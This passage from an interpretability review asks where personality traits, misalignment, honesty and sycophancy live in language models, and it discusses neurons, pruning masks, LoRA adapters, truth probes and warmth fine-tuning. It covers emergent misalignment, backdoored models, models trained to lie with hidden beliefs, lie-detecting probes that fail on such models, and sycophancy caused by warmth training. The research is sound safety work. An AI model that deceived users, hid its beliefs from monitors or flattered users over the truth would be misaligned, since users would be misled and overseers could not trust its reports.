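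If warmth works the same way, a neuron in layer 12 and another in layer 25 could both add reassurance in a form that later layers can use. This would help explain why DPN-LE can steer a model with small changes in twenty layers. It would also mean that a trait could originate in many places in the model.

The study's finding about facts is the most relevant to personality. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore distributed but still readable, whereas superposition had led researchers to expect that a fact spread over many neurons would be hidden among unrelated material.

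In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use neurons for practical tasks. They choose the neurons without any training, by reading their descriptions, their outputs and the passages that activate them most. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

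The steering result means that an existing neuron's output vector can be a good trait direction, and that a researcher can find it by reading. It doesn't show that the neuron produces the trait in ordinary use. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that context switches on and off. Steering keeps the vector on in every context, so it bypasses the part of the neuron that determines when it activates.

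### Objections and replies

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose in the other three families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

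Cammarata's essay suggests a reply based on image models, where a small network has one neuron for cars in general and a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If neurons in larger language models are also more specific, more neurons per token would be expected. This explanation defends the claim that neurons are readable, but it also implies that a trait is less local in a larger model. A small model's neuron for comforting people might become dozens of neurons in a large model, each for a situation such as bereavement, a failed exam or a sick pet.

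Inneratom-ai also objects that experts may make neurons look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens and a neuron in one expert receives a narrower range of text. In two models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the same tokens instead of the router. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the objection may not apply there. The group also calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes a part of each layer that is always on and that Goodfire left untouched.

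testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem that a better count would not solve. A description of a neuron reflects the prompts that researchers tried, and the main worry in safety is how a model behaves on prompts that nobody expected. A neuron that adds friendly phrases in ordinary web text might do something else when a user is threatening the model. Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer, because their descriptions let them write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. A good description can therefore reach beyond the data behind it. But strong activation is the range where descriptions work best, and it remains possible that many weak activations add up to a trait. Tigges and colleagues tested removing weak activations only for their effect on general abilities, and a model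 could become a good deal colder with hardly any change in its average loss.

### Neurons after fine-tuning

Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning avoids some of these difficulties, because the researcher only has to explain what changed. Shone and Dunlap did this for models fine-tuned to have backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from data that never mentions it. In their account, fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model.

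This agrees with Nadaf's evidence that emergent misalignment uses directions that existed before the harmful training. If a model already has neurons for threats, contempt and bad advice from training on text about villains, it may not need new ones to become malicious. Fine-tuning would then mostly change when the existing neurons fire. Labels written for the base model's neurons should therefore still be useful for auditing the fine-tuned model. However, deleting the neurons responsible for the malice could also remove the model's ability to write a convincing villain.

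Shone and Dunlap tested methods of unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An edit that makes a trait disappear from a model's replies could likewise leave the neurons that produce it intact.

### Local or merely readable

A trait is local if it depends on few neurons, and interpretable neurons would not by themselves guarantee that. A neuron is easier to interpret when it has fewer functions, but a trait such as warmth could still depend on a thousand neurons that each have one clear function.

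Suppose that 200 neurons each supply 0.5% of the gap between a model's warm and cold replies. If nobody knows what the individual neurons do, a developer can only steer the model along the whole warmth direction. If every neuron has a reliable label, the developer might find that 40 of them add pet names and compliments while 60 add reassurance. Switching off the 40 would make the model less gushing but still comforting, and would shrink the warmth gap by only a fifth. The labels make the edit more selective without changing how widely warmth is spread across neurons.

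The evidence so far fits the view that personality is spread across many neurons better than the view that it sits in a few. The two Big Five methods each involve hundreds or thousands of neurons, and far more pass an ordinary effect-size test. Even disrupting a single fact usually requires intervening on many neurons. Some narrower habits may be more concentrated, and researchers have proposed small groups of neurons associated with hallucination.

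A direct test would use the same logic as Arora's circuits. The model would read the same neutral reply after a warm system prompt and after a cold one, and researchers would rank neurons by how much each contributes to the difference in next-token predictions. They would then generate new replies under the cold prompt with the top 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons set to their warm values, and measure how much of the warmth returns. Equal numbers of random neurons would serve as a comparison. If ten neurons restored most of the warmth, and switching off the same ten under the warm prompt removed it, warmth would be local in the sense that matters for editing the model. If it took ten thousand, a developer could still use good labels to decide which of those neurons to leave alone.

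## Subsets of weights and the changes made by fine-tuning

A character that lasts from one conversation to the next must depend on the model's weights. Researchers have tried to locate it by deleting weights from a finished model and by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, argue that a model already contains a smaller network for each persona. They try to expose each network by setting the other weights to zero, without training.

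### Scoring and masking the weights

The method comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the weights that contribute least. Ye and colleagues run the model on 128 short texts that fit a persona and record the average size Aⱼ of each input j to a layer. If w_ij is the weight from input j to output i, its score is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,A_j$$

Each row of a weight matrix holds all the weights that feed one output. The method keeps the highest-scoring weights in each row and sets the rest to zero. The mask records which weights are kept.

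Here is an invented row of four weights, of which the mask keeps two:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average input, introverted text | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score, introverted text | **0.9** | **1.0** | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average input, extraverted text | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Score, extraverted text | **0.9** | 0.5 | **1.2** | 0.6 |

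The introvert mask keeps weights 1 and 2, and the extravert mask keeps 1 and 3. Weight 1 is in both because it is large and both texts use it. A weight that matters for grammar would score well under every persona for the same reason.

The contrastive version tries to remove this common part. It scores a weight by how differently two opposed personas use its input. Leaving out a small constant, the score for persona + against persona − is

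$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j^{+}-\mu_j^{-}}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^{+}+\sigma_j^{-}}}\right)$$

where μ is the average input, σ is its variance, and φ can be a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If the denominator is 1 throughout the example, weight 2 scores 0.5 for introversion, weight 3 scores 0.8 for extraversion, and weights 1 and 4 score zero for both. The method then gives one persona its best weights and bars the opposing persona from using them.

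### What the masks achieve

The team used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. The score above comes from Wanda. SparseGPT also takes into account how much each input varies. The table shows how accurately Llama-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, picks the answer that fits the persona. For each kind of mask, it gives the score from the better method.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
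|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 45.5% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary mask | 52.0% | 58.5% | 89.0% |
| Contrastive mask | 56.5% | 66.0% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

The masks beat prompting on all three behaviours and come close to fine-tuning on hallucination. The power-seeking result is weaker than it looks. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Prompting scored below that, and the best mask scored only slightly above it. Every score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 questions per test. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points, so the gain from 52.0% to 56.5% could easily be chance.

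Ye and colleagues also built masks for the 16 Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that is not a validated psychological test. Each type combines four choices: introversion or extraversion (I/E), intuition or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). With 60% of the weights deleted, the model's questionnaire answers matched the intended type 44% of the time with Wanda and 75% with SparseGPT. These answers are self-reports, and the gambling experiments on risk-taking showed that a model's self-reports can change without any change in its choices.

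### Separate networks or one shared network

If each persona had its own network, masks for opposite types should differ a lot. They barely do:

| Opposed pair | Average difference | Attention weights | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion, extraversion | 1.34% | 1.28% | 1.44% |
| Feeling, thinking | 1.08% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Judging, perceiving | 0.76% | 0.73% | 0.79% |
| Intuition, sensing | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.76% |

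Suppose that each mask keeps 40% of the weights and that the introvert and extravert masks differ in 1.34% of all entries. About 98% of the weights in the introvert mask are then also in the extravert mask. This looks much more like one pruned network with small adjustments than 16 separate networks. The adjustments may still matter. When switching masks changes the model's answers, those entries are the only thing that changed, and 1% of Llama-2-13B is more than a hundred million weights.

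Some neighbouring types did not separate at all. With the INFJ and INFP masks, the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 at layer 25 and 0.99 at layer 39. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak separation to the J/P and N/S dimensions. That fits INFJ and INFP, which differ only in J/P, but not ISTJ and ESTJ, which also failed to separate and differ only in I/E, the dimension with the largest mask difference. The size of the difference between two masks is evidently a poor guide to whether behaviour will differ.

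Pruning changes the model far more than the choice of persona does. At layer 25, the cosine between the unpruned model and the INFJ version is only 0.44. Ye and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would help show how much of the effect is specific to a persona. The first is with a mask built from neutral text. The second is between two masks built from different samples of the *same* persona's text, because a sample of 128 texts will produce some differences by chance. If two introvert masks differed by 1%, most of the 1.34% would be noise.

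The contrastive masks can't show whether the model already kept the two traits apart, because the method itself separates the masks. For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, contrastive scoring with Wanda lowered the overlap (the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either) from 0.40 to 0.18. Two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights would overlap by 0.25, so the contrastive masks may share less than chance would produce, as expected from a rule against sharing.

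A more useful experiment restored some of the deleted weights. Llama-3-8B normally answers as an ENFJ. Under the INFP mask, it scored 15 for perceiving and 4 for judging. Restoring one MLP matrix in layer 3 changed these scores to 6 and 13, while restoring an attention matrix in layer 0 changed them to 17 and 2. The deletions in layer 3 were therefore necessary for the INFP answers. But restoring the matrix also brings back weights that almost any persona's mask would have deleted, so the result doesn't show that layer 3 holds anything specific to INFP.

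*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes the kind of comparison that the mask study lacks, though for safety rather than personality. In five Llama and Qwen models, the researchers found the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most. The weight changes from harmful fine-tuning lay along these directions no more than those from maths fine-tuning did. The researchers then compared the part of each update along these directions with the same amount along random directions. The part along the alignment directions improved maths more when it came from the maths update, and increased harmfulness more when it came from the harmful update. When they trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and removed these directions from the update, both harmfulness and maths ability fell.

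*Any* update along these directions seems to have a large effect. Safety could still depend on a scattered set of individual weights, since the team tested only linear subspaces. The result shows why researchers need to test whether a set of weights affects a trait selectively before naming the set after that trait.

### Adding and subtracting a trait's weights

*Personality Vector*, whose finding on prompted and fine-tuned activations came up earlier, treats the whole change from fine-tuning as the trait. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that show a high or low level of one Big Five trait, then subtracts the original weights θ from the new ones:

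$$\varphi = \theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha\varphi$$

This method steers the model by changing its weights instead of its activations. The correlations between α and the measured trait were above 0.9. Varying α could move agreeableness between 1.1 and 4.9 on a five-point scale. The vectors also worked in a Korean version of the model, although the training dialogues were in English.

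However, the ten vectors overlap, with cosines above 0.3, even though five of them raise a trait and five lower one. A likely reason is that all the training data are chatty dialogues. If c is the change towards chattiness and t is the change in the trait, the vectors for the two poles are roughly

$$\varphi_{\text{high}} = c + t, \qquad \varphi_{\text{low}} = c - t$$

Suppose the high and low vectors for a trait are c + t and c − t, where c is the change they share. If c is 1.5 times as long as t and at a right angle to it, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.38. Subtracting the low vector from the model's weights then adds t but also removes c. *Personality Vector* describes this subtraction as raising the trait, but in its results all five scores fell below the original model's. Extraversion went from 2.80 to 2.75 and openness from 4.24 to 3.44. Some replies included disclaimers about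 being an AI without feelings. Half the difference between the high and low vectors would leave only t, so it is a better candidate for the trait's own change.

The same study provides good evidence that a trait does not depend on a handful of altered weights. Adding vectors for all five traits at once gave an average correlation of 0.58 between intended and measured strength. Setting a random half of each vector's entries to zero and doubling the rest raised the correlation to 0.65. If a trait depended on a few entries, deleting a random half of the entries should have made control worse.

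### How small the change can be

Low-rank adapters limit the size of the change from the start. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the standard formula for LoRA:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The original matrix W₀ stays fixed. Training changes only B, which has r columns, and A, which has r rows. The number r is the rank, and α sets the strength. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so for an input x the adapter adds

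$$\alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

A rank-1 adapter measures the input along one direction and adds to the output along another. In effect, it is a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has 26 million.

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that one such adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data can become broadly malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites this as the smallest case of an effect that appears across model families, sizes and training methods. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the result in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

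Turner's team had reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply during training, at the transition to misaligned behaviour. Rao and colleagues could not reproduce this internal signature. They saw a turn at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in the answers, and later phases of training had many turns with no obvious meaning. They also found that about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared, which is a reason for some caution about other reports of quick repairs.

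### More room, less malice

One might expect a larger adapter to produce more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found the opposite when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code:

| Rank of the adapter | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
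| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Training all the weights produced only 0.3% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so the easiest solution is to strengthen a bad persona the model already has. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill instead. The weight changes are consistent with this explanation. For adapters trained on insecure code, the share of the change along the persona direction was 3.7 times that of a random baseline, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

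That explanation doesn't cover every case. In the 7B and 14B versions, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32B model misaligned 22% of the time. When Drake and Eberstadt reduced that medical update to its few strongest directions and then added more back, misalignment returned gradually, so the change was spread over many directions. The same starting model can acquire a bad character through a concentrated change or a diffuse one, depending on the data and the training method.

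### How shared the misalignment direction is

Different weight changes may have similar effects on the activations. Soligo's team found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different data, and that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

Later attempts to remove misalignment this way had partial success. Nadaf eliminated only 36% of the misalignment by removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model while it generated text. Drake and Eberstadt reduced a medical model's misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% by ablating the model's own direction. Ablating it in every layer reduced them to 3.1%, but made the text less coherent. Ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model did not reduce misaligned answers.

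Estimates of the overlap also depend on how one measures it. Nadaf compared the activation shifts of models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and got a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt whitened the activations, rescaling them so that directions where all activations vary a lot no longer dominate. This lowered the cosine between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Across four kinds of training data, the whitened cosines ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, while repeated training on the same insecure code gave 0.75 to 0.84. The models share a component, but calling it "the misalignment direction" overstates how much of each model's change it covers.

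Some of the convergence extends to attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the same three kinds of advice. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 heads by how far each one's output moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads (one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, out of 36 layers) were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 0.001 such heads.

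They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall, so this is good evidence that the heads are necessary for much of the misalignment, although the test used only nine prompts and one small model. It doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the new character in those heads' weights. A head's output can also change because its inputs from earlier layers changed, and replacing the output undoes the effects of both weight and input changes. Restoring only the five heads' original weights, and leaving the rest of the model fine-tuned, could separate the two.

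### Why editing the stored change fails

Nadaf found that removing the persona directions from the activations throughout training prevented broad misalignment, but leaving the activations alone and stopping the weight updates from writing along the same directions had no effect. With this restriction on the weight updates, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it.

Edits made after training failed too. Only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona directions, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. In another test, Nadaf edited the matrices that write to the residual stream so they could no longer write along these directions. Injecting the persona directions into the edited model brought back the misaligned preferences as strongly as in the unedited one.

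This can happen in a model whose residual stream holds just two numbers. Suppose the persona direction is (0, 1), and fine-tuning adds a small adapter that writes (1, 0). A later layer, which fine-tuning did not change, writes (0, 3) whenever the first number is 1. The persona then appears in the activations, but the adapter's own output has no component along (0, 1), so deleting that component from the adapter changes nothing. Removing (0, 1) from the activations after the later layer removes the persona.

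Nadaf's edits all used the same simple method to translate an activation direction into weights, so a better method might succeed. The training runs with restricted weight updates also changed only two types of matrix, while the successful runs changed seven. Still, the results make it doubtful that someone could find a trait direction in the activations and delete it from the weights.

### A switch is not a store

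In the toy example, the adapter is sufficient to produce the persona but contains almost no information about how the persona behaves. That information is in the later layer.

In an extreme case, described in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which then reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, too little to contain arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Training with worked examples instead of rewards took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, so the size of a change also depends on the training method.

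A villainous persona, with its opinions on dictators, advice on crime and manner of speaking, is at least as complicated as school maths, so a rank-1 adapter probably can't store one either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If fine-tuning created a new persona from scratch, the earlier activations should be much less informative. This agrees with Shone and Dunlap's evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons.

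The position of a small adapter is also weak evidence of where a model's personality is located. A team could train a rank-1 adapter in each layer separately. If most of these adapters worked, the position of any one of them would reflect only where the team had put it.

Finding where the villain is stored would take a harder experiment. Researchers would delete a candidate set of weights from the original model, then try to bring the villain back with prompts, steering and newly trained rank-1 adapters. They would delete an equal number of random weights for comparison, and check that the model could still write a convincing hero. If it could, but every attempt to bring back the villain failed, there would be much stronger evidence that the character was stored in the deleted weights than there is for any adapter that can switch it on.

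## Honesty and warmth followed through the evidence

A trait name such as "honesty" can cover several behaviours that depend on different parts of a model, so two teams that both claim to have found honesty may have found different things.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. The model may not represent that the capital is Canberra. It may represent the fact but not use it, for example because a prompt has it playing a clueless tourist. It may be trying to mislead the user, or it may give way because the user sounded sure. Only trying to mislead is lying in the ordinary sense, but a benchmark that counts wrong answers would score all four cases the same.

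### Truth directions and truthfulness heads

Early work looked for honesty in what a model represents as true. Researchers give the model simple statements labelled true or false and fit a probe to its activations:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the activation, and the fitted weights w are the truth direction. A probe is appealing partly because it seems to offer a way around the model's answers, which are poor evidence of what the model takes to be true. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that anything in the prompt can affect the answer, so no clever prompt can reveal what the model "really thinks".

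*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used such probes to change a model's answers. It fitted one to the output of every attention head, ranked the heads by how accurately their probes separated true from false on held-back examples, and found that only a subset were strongly related to truth. It then shifted the top K heads while the model generated text:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \alpha\,\sigma_i\,\theta_i$$

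Here zᵢ is the head's output, θᵢ is its truthful direction, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction. With α = 5 and σᵢ = 0.4, the output moves by 2. The method leaves the other heads alone to disturb the model less.

The shift made answers to benchmark questions more truthful, so acting on these heads is sufficient in the weak sense. But the method chose the heads by how well information about truth could be read from them, and a head can carry such information even if the model doesn't normally use it to answer. Izawa's team instead chose its style modulation heads by what those heads write to the residual stream.

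### A scholar in the year 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether a truth direction produces a model's answer. Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

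Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the model's answer depended on those directions, removing them should have undone most of the effect. For example, if a persona raises the share of false statements the model calls true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in the effect still leaves the share at about 57%.

Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and with LoRA fine-tuning.

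A residual stream of two numbers is enough to reproduce this pattern. Suppose the probe uses only the first number, and later layers use only the second to choose an answer. For the statement that the Sun orbits the Earth, the activation is normally (−2, −3), so the probe outputs "false" and the model answers "false". The persona changes the activation to (1, 3), and both outputs become "true". The probe's output matches the model's answer in both cases, but setting the first number to zero doesn't change the answer.

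This is good evidence that a site where information can be read need not be the one that produces the answer. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The model might also represent truth along several directions, some of which survived the removal. The experiment concerns only the change that a persona causes, so the same directions could still matter when a model answers without one.

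Sturgeon and colleagues also had models role-play people from the past, but they reached a different conclusion about the probe. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on the truth representation, while emergent misalignment shifted that representation broadly. They compared falsehoods that the character would believe with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would reject. This comparison cancels out any rise in the probe's reading that a persona causes equally for both, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both studies still suggest that a persona can change a model's answers without working through its truth representation.

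### Probes for deception

A lie detector needs to recognise when a model represents one thing and says another. To test one, researchers need models whose beliefs they have verified, because a model trained to give false answers may have learned to believe them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that existing test models often failed this requirement, which makes earlier results, good and bad, hard to interpret.

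A team at the UK AI Security Institute built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs. They verified the beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. They then compared four detectors: a judge that reads this reasoning, a classifier based on token probabilities, and two activation probes, including a new kind of follow-up probe called Did-You-Lie.

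In tests on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Both probes and the probability classifier did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie, although Did-You-Lie kept the most signal. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, was 0.82. Cooney and colleagues note that this figure partly reflects how they chose the models, since they included only those whose hidden beliefs were readable in the written reasoning.

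The drop may occur because a probe can learn to detect the instruction to lie in a prompted model's context, and a model that learned to lie through training needs no such instruction. Whatever the reason, a probe that works only when a model is instructed to lie is not a reliable detector of deception.

### Hallucination neurons

A model that invents a book title may simply have no stored answer, so hallucination has more to do with failing to admit ignorance than with lying. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict when it would hallucinate, in a wide range of situations. The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in base models, so they probably arose before assistant training.

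Interventions on these neurons changed over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a request when the model shouldn't. A tendency to give the user *something* could cause invented answers, agreement with false claims and obedience to jailbreaks. If so, Gao and colleagues may have found part of what makes a model over-comply, rather than a component responsible for truthfulness.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) objects that the original work tested whether a classifier trained on one dataset worked on another, but never measured how much the sets of neurons for different tasks overlapped. A classifier can transfer even if a new search on the second task would find mostly different neurons.

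In Llama-3-8B, 0.1% of the MLP neurons is about 459 neurons. Two random sets of that size would share fewer than one neuron on average. If the sets linked to invented facts and to sycophancy shared 50, the overlap would be far above chance, but 89% of each set would be specific to its task. Showing that one small group of neurons causes both behaviours would require a much larger overlap, or an experiment in which silencing the shared neurons reduces both.

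### Yielding to the user

Sycophancy also covers several behaviours. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites a taxonomy that separates giving up a correct fact from adopting a user's opinion. It reports that earlier studies found sycophancy in particular layers, attention heads, MLP activations and the residual stream. Because sycophancy can be read from so many sites, reading it from one of them is weak evidence that it is localized there.

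Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used difference-in-means to find directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each one without affecting the others, and this held across model families and sizes. These directions are much more selective than the Big Five vectors, so a developer could in principle reduce sycophantic agreement without stopping the model from agreeing with users who are right.

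It doesn't follow that sycophantic agreement has a site of its own. Genuine and sycophantic agreement can use identical words, and differ only in whether the user's claim is true. Suppose a model represents agreeing along g and the truth of the claim along t, two perpendicular directions of equal length. The directions for the two behaviours are then roughly

$$v_{\text{genuine}} = g + t, \qquad v_{\text{sycophantic}} = g - t$$

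These two directions are also perpendicular, so steering along one doesn't change the reading on the other. The model would have two separately steerable directions, and sycophancy would be agreement combined with knowledge that the claim is false, with no special mechanism of its own. Jain's team also found distinct kinds of sycophancy, but removing the heads most associated with the warm kind had little effect.

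### Several kinds of warmth

A user who feels better might tell a model that they plan to stop taking prescribed tablets. A friendly reply would say the news is wonderful, while an agreeable one would support the plan. The model may also represent relief or affection internally, whether or not its reply expresses it. Concern for the user would mean urging them to speak to a doctor first, which could sound less warm than the cheerful replies.

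The best-known experiment on warmth is mostly about friendly style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as how far a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy, informal language, validation and words such as "we", while keeping the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

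Their automatic measure of warmth asks an older model, GPT-2, whether a text x is more likely to come from someone close or someone distant. In simplified form, it is

$$W(x) = \ln P(x \mid \text{"My friend said"}) - \ln P(x \mid \text{"The stranger said"})$$

If the text is four times as likely after the first phrase, W is about 1.4. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was 60%. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, which must refer to particular models or conditions, since none of the four averages is that large.

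The gap also depended on what else the user's message contained:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Yielding to the user can't explain all of this, because the warm models also did worse on plain trivia questions, which contain no opinion to agree with. In the analysis of false beliefs, the gap was 6.8 points when the user expressed no belief or emotion and 11 points when the user expressed a false belief. Greater willingness to agree may account for the increase of about 4 points, but the 6.8-point gap needs another explanation.

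### Warmth or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on almost anything can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. After this training, the models' error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm ones in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Warm replies were shorter, but correcting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

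Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher explain in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), that they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the first rewrite had introduced factual errors, the cold replies would probably have inherited them, so bad facts in the training data are an unlikely cause. But the warm prompt also asked for the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and for validation of feelings, so the training changed more than tone.

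Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the conversations instead. They rebuilt the dataset at almost ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three smaller models on the original replies and on warm rewrites. These are some of the accuracy scores:

| Test and model | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
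|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Misconceptions, Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Trivia, Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Trivia, Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Trivia, DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training without added warmth often did as much damage as training with it. For these small models, much of the damage comes from learning to imitate a different kind of conversation.

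The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. The cold control used Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, which may withstand fine-tuning better than models with eight billion parameters. Shi's team also tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Ibrahim's team had models answer in their own words, but saw little damage on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both studies required written answers to trivia questions, on which the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower than the versions with the original tone, while the warm version of DeepSeek scored higher.

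The sycophancy test used by Shi and colleagues could barely detect further harm, because the original models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time. Also, the warm replies went through a rewriting model and the original ones didn't, so if rewriting improved the replies in other ways, it could hide harm from warmth. Neutral rewrites would be a better control than the original replies.

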